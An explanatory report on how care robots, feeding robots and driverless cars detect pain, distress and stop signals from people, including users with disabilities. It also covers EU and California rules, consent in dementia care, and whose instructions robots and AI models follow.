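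A pain detector can also give a graded estimate instead of a yes or no. *An Optimized Stimulation Control System for Upper Limb Exoskeleton Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* uses fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, because the exact threshold of pain is usually uncertain. A robot can then reduce the intensity or range of an exercise as the estimate rises. In the stretching exercise, the robot might lift more slowly after a slight wince, and stop and ask after a strong one.

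### What to do after someone reports pain

A robot that detects someone's pain still needs a rule for what to do about it. Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, tested a sequence of responses on a robot arm that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm. If the person types that it hurts, the robot pauses and asks whether to continue more gently or give up. If they want to continue, it slows down and then checks whether the new speed is better. If they ask for a speed slower than the robot can manage, it abandons the task.

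In two of three trials, the robot reached its lowest speed and ended the attempt at the elbow. In the third, the person was comfortable after the robot slowed down twice, and it finished putting on the sleeve. The person had to type every complaint, so the trials tested how the robot responded to reported pain, not whether it could detect pain. The only participants were two healthy members of the research group, and their reports of pain were part of the test.

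The robot separately paused if the force on the sleeve exceeded 35 newtons, which normally meant the sleeve had snagged. An injured shoulder can hurt under a very light pull. In the trial the paper describes most fully, the force peaked at about 5 newtons before the person reported pain, so the force limit alone would not have stopped the robot. The limit was still valuable for snags. When the researchers switched off all these safeguards, forces rose to between 40 and 60 newtons and the participants had to press the emergency stop.

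Slowing down is not always gentler, because if the sleeve is already twisting someone's elbow, a slower pull keeps the elbow twisted for longer. The robot should first stop adding force and, if it can do so safely, release some of the tension. It can then ask whether to continue, go back or call a person. Nobody should have to type an answer with one arm in a sleeve, and Rafiq and colleagues plan to add speech.

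Before physiotherapy, the patient and therapist can agree on how much pain to accept. If the patient shows signs of pain within that limit, the robot can check with them, and it can stop if the pain seems to exceed the limit. If it can't tell, it should stop increasing the stretch while it asks.

### Do these detectors work for everyone?

The experiments on arousal and pain were too small to show whether the detectors work equally well across skin colours, ages and levels of facial movement. Renz and colleagues tested only young men, Shilon and colleagues tested only two people, and Zheng and colleagues' classifiers covered only seven patients. Stiber and colleagues included a wider range of ages, from 19 to 55, but only 14 people used their robot's face reading.

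Pain detectors will probably work better for some groups than for others. A wristband that measures the pulse with light has to work through the wearer's skin, and face-reading software has to distinguish a wince from lines that are always there. People whose faces move very little may give the software almost nothing to detect. Developers should therefore publish the share of painful moments that a detector misses for each group. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 20, they would need to test about 59 independent painful moments in each group without a single miss. Repeated stretches by one person would not be independent, so developers would need to recruit many people.

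European Union lawmakers had similar doubts about software that infers emotions. *Recital 44* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mentions the software's limited reliability and the risk of discrimination. It also notes that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except systems intended for medical or safety reasons. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, quotes the provision in comments to the Dutch data protection authority.

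The ban applies to systems that use biometric data, which includes facial expressions, posture and body movements, according to the law firm Freshfields. Freshfields also reports that the European Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions, so it could affect a factory robot that tries to infer a worker's intentions from their posture.

*Recital 18* lists happiness, anger, surprise and embarrassment among the emotions and intentions it covers, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the detection of obvious expressions and gestures, such as a frown, a hand movement or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives an example from the Commission's guidelines, in which software that detects a smile is recognising an emotion only if it infers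 that the person is happy.

| What a factory robot does | Probable position under the ban |
| --- | --- |
| Stops when a worker raises a palm | Not emotion recognition |
| Stops when it detects that a worker is in pain | Not emotion recognition |
| Slows down when it infers that a worker is afraid | Emotion recognition, with a good case for the safety exception |
| Changes the pace of work according to workers' moods | Banned, unless it has a genuine medical or safety purpose |

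Stiber and colleagues' method would be a borderline case in a European factory. Their software infers possible errors directly from facial movements, without naming an emotion, so a manufacturer could argue that it only detects expressions. A regulator could reply that it in effect detects surprise, which is on the recital's list. The safety exception would be hard to claim if the robot used the method only to detect mistakes such as picking up the wrong pipe.

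The exception is narrow. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that, according to the Commission, the exception does not cover systems that monitor general wellbeing, so an employer could not use it to justify software that looks for burnout or depression. An employer would have a much stronger argument for a robot that inferred fear only to keep workers from flinching into its path, provided the employer did not also use the data to identify nervous workers.

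The ban does not apply outside work and education. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice. A robot in a private home could therefore infer that its owner is afraid, although other rules, including data protection law, would still apply. A care home is more complicated because it is a workplace for the staff but not for the residents. In the safest design, the robot would infer emotions only from the resident it is helping and ignore the nurses' faces. It would still be allowed to detect that a nurse has trapped a finger, since the Act does not count pain as an emotion.

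### The law in late 2026

The ban remains in force, but the EU has changed other parts of the Act. In June 2026, the European Parliament and then the Council approved amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), says they simplify compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. ALFIE's commentary *EU AI Act implementation* (November 2026) explains that they delay some duties and add restrictions on harmful uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes.

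The most important change for robots concerns high-risk systems, which the Act allows under strict conditions. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that those conditions no longer apply directly to machinery and its AI-powered safety components. A pain detector that stops a robot arm could be such a component. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the rules under the Machinery Regulation.

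Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that would help explain why. The Machinery Regulation's rule on recording safety decisions will partly address this concern once it applies. If a robot then failed to stop for someone in pain, investigators might be able to see what its software had concluded. They would still need to know whether its developers had ever tested it on people who show pain the way that person did.

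## People who cannot give the standard signals

A robot that waits for a clear "stop", a raised palm or a pressed button can fail people with disabilities. Some people can't give a signal the robot recognises. Someone paralysed from the neck down can't raise a palm, and a person with slurred speech may say "stop" and get no response. Others may give signals they don't intend. A muscle spasm can look like pulling away, a tic can look like a nod, and software can mistake the lopsided expression of someone with facial palsy, a weakness of the facial muscles, for a grimace.

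Weak movements mostly cause missed stops and involuntary movements mostly cause false ones, so adjusting a detector's sensitivity to reduce one error increases the other. A detector that can notice the slight movement of a nearly paralysed hand will also react to twitches in a hand that has spasms.

Robots that feed people are a good test of both problems. Their users often have little voluntary movement, and the robot brings a fork to their face up to 30 times a meal.

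### Starting, pausing and refusing a bite

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that people operate from a web app on their own phone, tablet or laptop, with whatever assistive device they already use. The user selects a piece of food on a camera image, and the arm skewers it and waits. When the user gives the go-ahead, the robot detects their face, moves the fork to their mouth in a straight line and stays there until they send it away.

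By default, every step needs a press. Users can refuse a bite by not pressing or, if the fork is already on its way, by pressing "pause" and then "back". A lock on the screen shows when the robot won't move without a press. Users who want fewer presses can switch on "auto-continue", which, for example, lets the robot approach as soon as its camera detects a face at the expected distance.

Five people with motor impairments and a co-author with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) each ate a meal with the robot in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. Afterward, the co-author and four of the five participants agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe. The co-author later used the robot at home for ten meals over five days.

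How easily they could direct the robot depended on how they operated the app:

| Control | Typical time to choose a bite | Usable while chewing? | Usable while others talk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice | 22 seconds | No | No |
| Mouth joystick | 10 seconds | No | Yes |
| Touch or stylus | About 6 seconds or less | Yes | Yes |

The user clicks the joystick by sucking air through a straw, which can make them choke if they have food in their mouth. The man who used voice control had to finish chewing, which took about 30 seconds, and then wait for a gap in the conversation before he could send the fork away. A control can therefore work in a test before the meal but be unavailable when the person wants the robot to move back.

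Voice control also treated conversation as commands. When the same man mentioned a number, his phone registered it as a button press and opened a video page. On another participant's phone, voice control may have opened browser pages while people were talking. Neither mistake moved the arm, but people might easily say "back" or "retry" over dinner.

A participant pressed "back" by mistake while auto-continue was on. The robot withdrew the fork, found his face again and returned straight to his mouth. It would have done the same if he had meant to press "back". The researchers fixed this fault, and other designers should also make a refusal cancel any automatic go-ahead until the person gives a new one.

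### Reaching an emergency stop

The feeding robot's emergency stop was a standard accessibility button, which the researchers mounted wherever each person could reach it. A program checked 60 times a second that the button was connected and that nobody had pressed it. The robot stopped if it received no all-clear message from the program for half a second. At its top speed near the face, the fork could travel 6 centimetres in that time.

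During the six meals of the first study, people pressed the button or tried to on three occasions:

- The arm made an unexpectedly large swing, and a researcher's attempt to press the button did not register. A colleague shut down the control software instead.
- At the next meal, the arm made another large swing. The co-author pressed the button and the robot stopped immediately.
- A participant pressed it by accident, and researchers had to restart the software.

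The button failed once and then worked again before the researchers replaced its worn adapter after the second of these meals, so a single successful test would not have revealed the fault. Such a fault matters more for people with paralysis, who may be unable to push the arm away or lean out of its path. They need a second way to stop the robot, one that doesn't share a cable with the first.

A stop button that only other people can reach is useful but insufficient. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people controlled a home robot through the electrical activity of their muscles. The robot's built-in stop button was on its head, where a caregiver or researcher could press it. A steering error once caused the arm to touch a user's torso. The contact caused no injury, and the robot also limits the force of its motors.

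An accidental press does more harm when the user needs someone else to restart the robot. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a full stop was worthwhile if the chance of a real need was above 0.5 per cent. If the harm from a false stop is set at 60 instead of 5, because the person has to wait for help with a fork in front of their face, that threshold rises to about 5.7 per cent. Designers should give the user a restart control they can operate themselves rather than make the robot less ready to stop.

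### When an open mouth is a command

Pressing a button for every bite is tiring, and *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) points out that it is difficult for people with cognitive disabilities. Many feeding robots therefore treat an open mouth as the go-ahead. However, people also open their mouths to talk, laugh, yawn and cough.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested a feeding robot for five days in the homes of two co-authors with disabilities. The robot says "Please open your mouth when ready" and waits before bringing the food. One user found that an ordinary open-mouth signal would go off whenever he talked, so at a social meal he used one he had created, which required him to keep his mouth open. The other user found that the standard detector responded only to a very wide opening, so they could talk without triggering it, and they kept it.

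The second user nodded to signal that they had finished drinking or wiping their mouth. But they had to lean forward to reach the straw, and the robot registered this as a nod and moved away too soon. They replaced the nod with a button.

Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, tried to do without deliberate signals. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone on the throat, which together pick up head movements, chewing and talking. Software estimates how many seconds remain until the person will want the next bite, and the robot follows a simple rule:

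move if estimated time ≤ τ; otherwise pause

The user sets τ, and a higher value makes the robot more assertive. Fifteen people without motor impairments compared this method, which uses wearable sensors, with an open-mouth trigger and with a bite every 45 seconds. Thirteen ranked the sensor-based method first overall. When they ate alone, all 15 found the timing appropriate with the sensors and with the open-mouth trigger. When they ate with others, 13 found it appropriate with the sensors and 11 with the open-mouth trigger.

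But people tended to open their mouths as the fork arrived, and this movement, which had summoned the other robot, made this one pause. For a later test with two users with motor impairments, the researchers made the robot complete its approach once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This works for someone waiting to eat, but the robot would also keep moving if the person started to cough when it was 4 centimetres away. The robot should override only pauses based on the software's estimate, never an emergency stop or a limit on force.

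The two users chose opposite extremes for τ, and both enjoyed their meals. One had tried only the least assertive setting, so his choice is weak evidence about his preferences, but the results suggest that one fixed value would not suit everyone.

A robot should treat an open mouth as a command to bring food only when it has just offered a bite and the person has agreed to use that signal. The mouth should also open wider or stay open longer than it does in that person's ordinary speech.

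A feeding robot should stop the fork when the person turns their head, even if they are only greeting a friend and not refusing the food. One of the people Jenamani and colleagues interviewed said that if they turned to look at something, the robot should not try to feed them in that position. Turning back doesn't show that the person wants the bite, so the robot should wait for a new go-ahead. If someone can't turn their head, the robot must not infer anything from the fact that they are still facing it.

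Robots also need to be careful about treating silence as a command. The robot in *FEAST* picks up food if the user presses nothing for ten seconds. This is reasonable while the fork is over the plate, because the robot still waits for an open mouth before approaching. One user extended a similar countdown to 100 seconds at a social meal and still kept watching it. A countdown should never move a fork towards someone's face, because a person in trouble may be unable to respond.

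### Spasms, tics and unfamiliar signs of distress

A spasm can throw a person's head towards a feeding robot's fork. Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues* reports that a feeding robot has to cope with spasms even when the utensil is inside the mouth. The robot it describes tracks the mouth continuously instead of locating it once and relying on the person to keep still.

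The best first defence doesn't depend on what caused the movement. Nanavati and colleagues' robot stops if the force on the fork exceeds 1 newton, about the weight of 100 grams, while the fork is approaching the face. *FEAST*'s utensil has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, leaving only the tip of the fork in the person's mouth.

Deciding what the robot should do next is harder. Suppose a person's head jerks aside in a spasm ten times an hour, and they refuse food with the same movement once every two hours. Only 1 jerk in 21 is a refusal. A robot that took the food away each time would make it hard for this person to eat, but one that ignored every jerk would press food on them after they had refused it. The robot could instead hold still for three seconds after each jerk, then wait for the usual go-ahead. Holding still for the ten spasms would take half a minute an hour. Better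 still, the person could choose a way of refusing that doesn't look like their spasms, such as closing their lips or pressing a switch with their cheek.

Some people have a tic that sometimes makes them say "stop" without meaning it as a command. The robot can't tell the difference, so it should still halt. The person might agree with the robot's operator beforehand that the word will cause only a brief hold, and use a switch when they want the robot to stay still. This is the person's decision, like choosing a different stop word for a game. The robot should not conclude from repeated false alarms that it can ignore the word.

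For someone with facial palsy, software should at least compare a possible grimace with that person's own resting face, not an average one. If both sides of the face are weak, the robot needs other evidence, such as a squeeze of the hand or a muscle tightening against the movement.

Autistic people vary widely in how they show distress. Some go quiet, rock, cover their ears or laugh, and rocking can also be a sign of pleasure. Some always avoid eye contact, so looking away from the robot is weak evidence of how they feel. A detector trained on other people's faces may miss an autistic person's distress and raise an alarm when they are happy. Designers can ask each person, and people who know them well, how that person shows distress. Until the designers know, the robot should pause and ask when it detects an unfamiliar change in behaviour, and it should accept answers other than speech.

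### Speech that software misunderstands

Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders in which nervous system damage affects control of the muscles used for speaking. It can blur consonants, distort vowels and change the rhythm of a sentence. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that word error rates often exceed 30 per cent for people with moderate dysarthria and 60 per cent for people with severe dysarthria.

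Speech recognition is improving for people with impaired speech, but typical speakers have benefited more. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and five for speech without dysarthria. The challenge gave developers over 400 hours of recordings from more than 500 people with disabilities. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (November 2026) reported a character error rate (like word error rate, but counted in letters) of 7.81 per cent on one of the project's test sets, compared with 15.26 per cent for the official baseline.

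Training a recogniser on one person's voice can help a lot, because someone with dysarthria tends to make the same errors each time. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) reached a character error rate of 7.3 per cent for one Hungarian speaker, using only a few minutes of their dysarthric speech. *EvolveCaptions* (2025), which covers the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, cites earlier work in which most participants achieved usable accuracy after recording three or four minutes.

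Like the error rates for shouted speech, these don't measure how often a robot would miss "stop". If a recogniser got each letter wrong 7.81 per cent of the time, independently, it would misspell a four-letter word about 28 per cent of the time. But real errors cluster in particular speakers and sounds, so the rate for "stop" could be far lower or higher, depending on the speaker. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that a word error rate is not enough to judge whether a system is useful to someone with a speech disorder.

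A stop command doesn't need to be a word. If a person can reliably make a long "aah" but not the consonants in "stop", the robot can learn that sound instead. They should record it in a quiet room, when they are tired, and with food in their mouth, and check that it doesn't sound like their laugh or cough.

### Signing, switches and muscle signals

A deaf person may miss the question in "pause and ask". If the robot says "Does that hurt?" and gets no reply, it must not conclude that the person is content. It could show the question on a screen, but the person has to be able to see the screen. One of *FEAST*'s users couldn't look at the app while the robot held a cloth to his mouth, and wanted to be able to ask it, "what am I supposed to do right now?" He suggested a small display on the gripper, which would also help deaf users.

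The review of factory gestures found that sign languages are difficult to adapt to robot control. The American Sign Language sign for "stop" normally uses both hands, with the edge of one striking the palm of the other, so a person can't make the full sign while a care robot is holding one of their arms. Signers also raise their eyebrows to mark a yes-or-no question, which face-reading software could mistake for surprise. A robot should accept a one-handed "stop", and its designers should test it with fluent signers whose arms are partly occupied.

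People with very little movement have directed robots in many other ways. A user of *FEAST* moved a cursor with a tracker that followed a reflective dot on his nose. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), Henry Evans used a head tracker and a mouse to feed himself with a robot at his home in California. The muscle-signal study screened 23 hand and wrist gestures, including rest, and used five of them to control the robot. Engineers have also built a meal-assistance robot controlled by EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

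*Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (2025) distinguishes active control, in which a person's intentional actions directly trigger the robot, from passive control, in which the robot acts on implicit signals from wearable sensors. The same sensor can serve both. A muscle sensor might detect an attempt to close the hand, which is a command if the person has agreed to use it as one, or a general tightening of the arm, which is only a symptom. Designers should distinguish the two so that a person who tenses up in fright doesn't accidentally steer the robot.

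Active control through a cursor delays stopping because the person first has to move the cursor to the button, and may have to look away from the robot to do so. A switch that only stops the robot avoids both delays. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers are already expected to adapt controls to operators' foreseeable characteristics, and for these users that has to include the stop control.

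### Assent and dissent

Some people can move and speak but can't fully understand what a robot is about to do. Dementia researchers face a similar problem when a potential participant may lack the capacity to consent. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* describes two ways of respecting that person's wishes. Researchers can seek *assent*, an affirmative agreement from someone who understands at least a little of what is involved and can communicate a choice. They can also give the person an opportunity to *dissent*. Even with assent, a surrogate, such as a relative with legal authority, must consent before researchers can enrol the person.

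People can express assent and dissent without words. *A Tale of Two Capacities* explains that researchers should respect dissent, which may be expressed through verbal or physical signs of distress. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, an assistant on a hospital ward judged patients' assent and dissent from their words, facial expressions and body language.

Dissent requires less of a person than assent does. *Children and bioethics* says that a child's dissent carries substantial weight and requires little or no understanding. Machine safety rules make a similar distinction between stopping and starting. If a person with dementia pulls their arm away, that is a reason for the robot to stop, even if the person doesn't know what the robot is for and can't explain the objection.

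*Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* applied these ideas while caregivers physically moved people with dementia, for example out of a chair. The researchers asked for assent close to the time of each video recording, adapted the explanation to the person and gave them time to respond. They did not include anyone who seemed displeased or more anxious, or anyone whose expression they were unsure how to interpret.

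Dissent is harder to respect in ordinary care than in research. Researchers can switch off the camera, but a person who refuses help may still need to get out of a chair. *Children and bioethics* notes that overriding a child's refusal is arguably easier to defend in treatment than in research, because doctors sometimes have a duty to treat a child who objects. That argument doesn't fully apply to adults with dementia, who may have held firm views about their own bodies for decades. It also depends on a clinician having judged that the particular treatment is necessary now.

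### A robot that washes or dresses someone

Caregivers sometimes describe a person who pushes them away, grabs a sleeve or hits out during a wash as "resistant to care". This behaviour may be the clearest communication the person can manage, but the label makes it sound like an obstacle to the task. The water may be cold, or a joint may hurt. The person may not recognise whoever is undressing them, in which case fighting back is reasonable.

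*Manip4Care* (2025) presents a robot that moves people's limbs so that it can wash or dress them. Suppose such a robot is washing a woman with dementia. Her son has agreed to the wash, and she nodded when the robot showed her the sponge. When it lifts her arm, she pulls the arm back and cries out.

The robot should stop lifting and let her take her arm back, supporting it if necessary. When she nodded, she agreed to the sponge but perhaps not to the lift, and her son's agreement allowed the robot to offer a wash but not to overcome her resistance. The robot can then cover her with a towel, since leaving someone wet and half undressed also does harm. It might then try warming the water, showing her the sponge again or letting her wash her own arm. If she still pulls away, it should call a caregiver.

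If a wash is urgent, perhaps because of an infected wound, a person should decide whether to go ahead despite her objection, and should be in the room. A robot can't reliably tell whether she is frightened, in pain or simply unwilling, and she needs different help in each case. A caregiver who takes over can also notice when comforting her has become more important than the wash.

A robot should ask again before each new kind of contact, such as moving from a person's arm to their chest, and allow plenty of time for an answer. It should not count a lack of resistance as assent. The person may be exhausted, sedated or too weak to pull away, or may have stopped objecting because people often ignored their objections. A robot that records how often a person resists should report a sudden drop as well as a rise.

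### One stop signal, several, or a personal one

Designers could respond to these differences in three ways. They could choose one universal stop signal, such as a red button. They could make the robot stop for any of several signals, such as a button, the word "stop" or a raised palm. Or they could let each user choose their own signal.

| Design | False stops | Missed stops | A stranger who must stop the robot |
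| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One universal signal | Few, if it is hard to make by accident | Every time, for people who can't make it | Easy, if the signal is obvious and within reach |
| Several equivalent signals | More, because each signal adds its own | Fewer, for anyone who can make at least one | Likely to try something that works |
| Signals set by each user | Few, if their involuntary movements don't resemble the signal | Few for that user, until their abilities change | Unlikely to guess the signal |

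Accepting several signals has a cost that designers can estimate. If a person uses two signals and the failures are independent, then

share of stops missed = m₁ × m₂

false stops per day = f₁ + f₂

where m is the share of attempts that each signal misses and f is the number of false stops it causes. If someone's voice fails 1 time in 5 and their switch 1 time in 20, using both fails only 1 time in 100. If the voice recogniser causes two false stops a day and the switch one, the robot will stop needlessly three times a day. For a person who can't speak, m₁ is 1, and the recogniser adds false stops without catching any of their real ones. Failures may not be independent either, because one severe spasm could prevent a person from speaking and from pressing the switch.

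Personal signals avoid much of this waste, but they are hard to test thoroughly. *FEAST* learns a new gesture from three to five examples and a similar number of counterexamples. Even if the gesture then worked in five out of five tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Missed gestures matter more when the gesture is the person's only way to stop the robot than when it means "bring me the next bite", which they can repeat. Participants also told Jenamani and colleagues that a person's abilities may change during the day or as a disease progresses.

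The best design combines the three. Every robot that touches people should have an obvious stop button that a visitor can find without instructions, and should respond to common signals such as "stop". Each user should also have at least one stop signal that they can make lying down, with their mouth full and with either arm in the robot's grip, and should test it at the start of every session. Start signals can all be personal, since a stranger doesn't need to be able to tell the robot to begin feeding.

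Users should be free to add stop signals, but no personal setting should disable the stop button. A visitor who sees the user choking should be able to stop the robot without knowing that it responds to a long "aah". *FEAST* sets a useful precedent by letting users add only three kinds of new step to its routines: pausing, waiting for a gesture and retracting the arm.

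## Whose signals count

A person has *standing* if they are entitled to have a given robot obey a given kind of signal. For example, a visitor has standing to stop a feeding robot but not to tell it to serve another bite.

Standing to command a robot can come from a job, as it does for the physiotherapist who plans a stretching exercise, or from the law, as it does for a police officer directing traffic. The person doing the exercise has standing because it is their arm. A visitor has none of these claims, but a moving machine can hurt anybody near it, and the visitor may be the first to notice the danger. That is enough reason for the robot to obey a visitor who says "stop", but not one who says "higher".

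| Person near the care robot | Start or extend the stretch | Stop it | Restart it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person whose arm it is | Yes, within the physiotherapist's limits | Yes | Yes |
| The physiotherapist | Yes, if the person agrees | Yes | Yes, if the person agrees |
| A carer | Only if the person has asked for their help | Yes | Only if the person has asked for their help |
| A visitor, or a child who lives there | No | Yes | No |

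Crane crews have one signaller at a time because two people giving directions may want the arm in different places. Anyone may signal a stop, since everyone who does so wants the same thing. A robot also has to work out who is speaking before it accepts a direction, but it can obey a stop without identifying anyone.

### Conditions for accepting an order

Even someone with standing can give an order that a robot should refuse. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions for accepting one:

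- *Knowledge.* The robot knows how to do the task.
- *Capacity.* It is physically able to do it.
- *Goal priority and timing.* It can do the task right now.
- *Social role and obligation.* Its role obliges it to do the task for this person.
- *Normative permissibility.* The task would not violate a principle, such as one against causing harm.

They built a simple version into the software of a Nao, a small humanoid robot. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do ordinary tasks, and an administrator can also oblige it to do tasks reserved for administrators. The robot adopts a task as its goal under this rule:

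obliged(task) ∧ ¬permitted(not doing the task) ⇒ goal(task)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means that the goal follows. In the example, the robot may refuse only dangerous actions, and an action is dangerous if it might harm anyone, including the robot.

In a demonstration, a robot sat down and stood up when a person told it to. The person then told it to walk forward, towards a drop. The robot accepted the goal, but its sonar found no support ahead, so it abandoned the attempt and explained why. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already detected the drop, so a safety rule kept it from adopting the goal, and it replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, which the software treated as an exception to the rule, and the robot walked at the next order. In another demonstration, the robot refused an order because the speaker did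 not have the right social relationship to it.

The authority to vouch for safety should be at least as hard to get as the authority to give the order, because the promise switched off a safeguard. The published rule allows exceptions but does not restrict who can supply one. If a care robot refuses to lift someone out of bed without a second helper, a visitor should not be able to change that by saying "I've got her."

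Another difficulty is that a supervisor's wishes oblige the robot even when it has only inferred them. This makes sense for indirect requests such as "Could you deliver the package?" But if the robot also inferred wishes from glances, it might deliver a parcel because the supervisor looked at it. The robot should not treat a cue as a command just because the person giving it has the standing to issue commands.

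The conditions also fit orders to act better than orders to stop. A robot that applied the social-role condition to every order would refuse a visitor's "stop", because a visitor is neither a supervisor nor an administrator. Briggs and Scheutz presented their demonstrations as a proof of concept and planned more systematic tests. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* defended the general idea on the grounds that software that obeyed everybody would create "an enormous and destructive mess". That is a good argument against letting everyone direct a robot, but a much weaker one against letting everyone stop it.

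### Police officers and driverless cars

Some of the strangers who signal to driverless cars have the authority to direct them. In California, a driver must obey a uniformed officer's lawful signals, even when the officer waves them through a red light. People controlling traffic at roadworks have similar authority. A driverless car has nobody inside to recognise the officer or take the blame for ignoring the signal.

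California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its driving software is designed to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local traffic rules, except when safety requires otherwise. The duty to obey hand signals therefore applies to the car through its manufacturer. The exception would let the car stay put if an officer waved it forward without noticing a lorry.

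The rules give emergency officials other ways to direct a car. Since July 2026, manufacturers of lighter driverless vehicles have had to provide a telephone line and a voice link at the vehicle, each connecting officials to remote staff within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Remote staff for heavy lorries without a driver on board must follow directions from first responders and traffic control workers when a detour is necessary.

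Officials can use a voice link to move a car that has misunderstood them, and the remote staff can ask who is calling. The car still needs to recognise hand signals, because at 40 kilometres per hour it covers about 330 metres in 30 seconds.

In 2019, the driverless taxi company Waymo released a video of a test car at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights had failed. According to Digital Trends, the software identified a police officer in the middle of the junction and marked the officer with a yellow rectangle. GearBrain's *Waymo driverless cars now understand hand signals from police officers* reported, based on Waymo's description, that the car stopped before the junction and waited for the officer's signal. A single video can't show how the software distinguished the officer from a pedestrian, or whether the car would have gone at the same moment without the signal.

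Later evidence is stronger but still short on detail. Waymo (2024) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had confirmed, on a closed course, that Waymo's cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. The announcement omits how many signals the cars missed or misread. Waymo also trains the people who give the signals, by its own count more than 35,000 first responders from over 150 agencies.

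A car that recognises a gesture must also judge whether the person making it has authority, since anyone can buy a reflective jacket. The threshold used earlier for deciding when to stop also applies here. Suppose that crossing a red light on a false signal is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly for a genuine officer. The car should then cross only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the signal is genuine. It needs far less evidence to stop. Before following a wave through a red light, the car can reduce the risk by checking that the crossing traffic has stopped, as an officer would expect a human driver to do.

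The best-documented failures involve cars blocking the way. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes Waymo cars blocking junctions in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout disabled the traffic lights. In 2023, the city's fire department complained after dozens of incidents in which driverless vehicles interfered with emergency teams. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a police officer in Nashville who had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. None of these accounts establishes that a car misread a hand signal, but they show why the authority to stop a car is not enough, since an officer also has to be able to make a car move if it has stopped in front of a fire engine.

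New California rules may produce better evidence about hand signals. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an alleged traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents this as a way to hold manufacturers accountable for moving violations. If officers issue notices when cars fail to follow their signals, investigators will be able to count at least the reported failures.

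### How AI companies rank instructions

Many newer robots use general AI models to interpret what people say and do, and the companies that make such models publish rules about whose instructions the models should follow. They wrote these rules mainly for chatbots and software agents, but the question of who may give commands is the same for robots.

The Model Spec contains OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should prioritize the higher level when two conflict. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, so a user who asks for help making a bomb should not get it. Other policies are only defaults, so a user can override the usual policy against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them.

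*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises the order of priority as platform, developer, user and then guideline. Within a level, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) directed the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories of request. The Model Spec has changed since, most recently in August 2026, but the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention a change to the ranking.

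*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the word *principals* for those whose instructions Claude models should give weight to. They are Anthropic, operators (companies and individuals who build products with Claude) and users, generally trusted in that order. A person's status depends on their role in the conversation. If a robot company built its care robot on Claude, the company would be an operator and the resident talking to the robot would be a user. By the same reasoning, an off-duty physiotherapist visiting an aunt would be a visitor.

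The order is not strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against their basic interests, and Claude should always refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk. By analogy, a care home could forbid its robot from raising anyone's arm above shoulder height, and the robot should then refuse a resident who asks it to. But the home could not tell the robot to ignore a resident who says "stop", because that would turn the robot against the person it is meant to help.

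Other people in a conversation are not principals. When Claude translates for someone, it acts on that person's behalf and does not take orders from the other speaker, though it should still be considerate to them. Likewise, a robot has a duty to avoid hurting a visitor whether or not the visitor can give it instructions.

### A written sign and a stranger's wave

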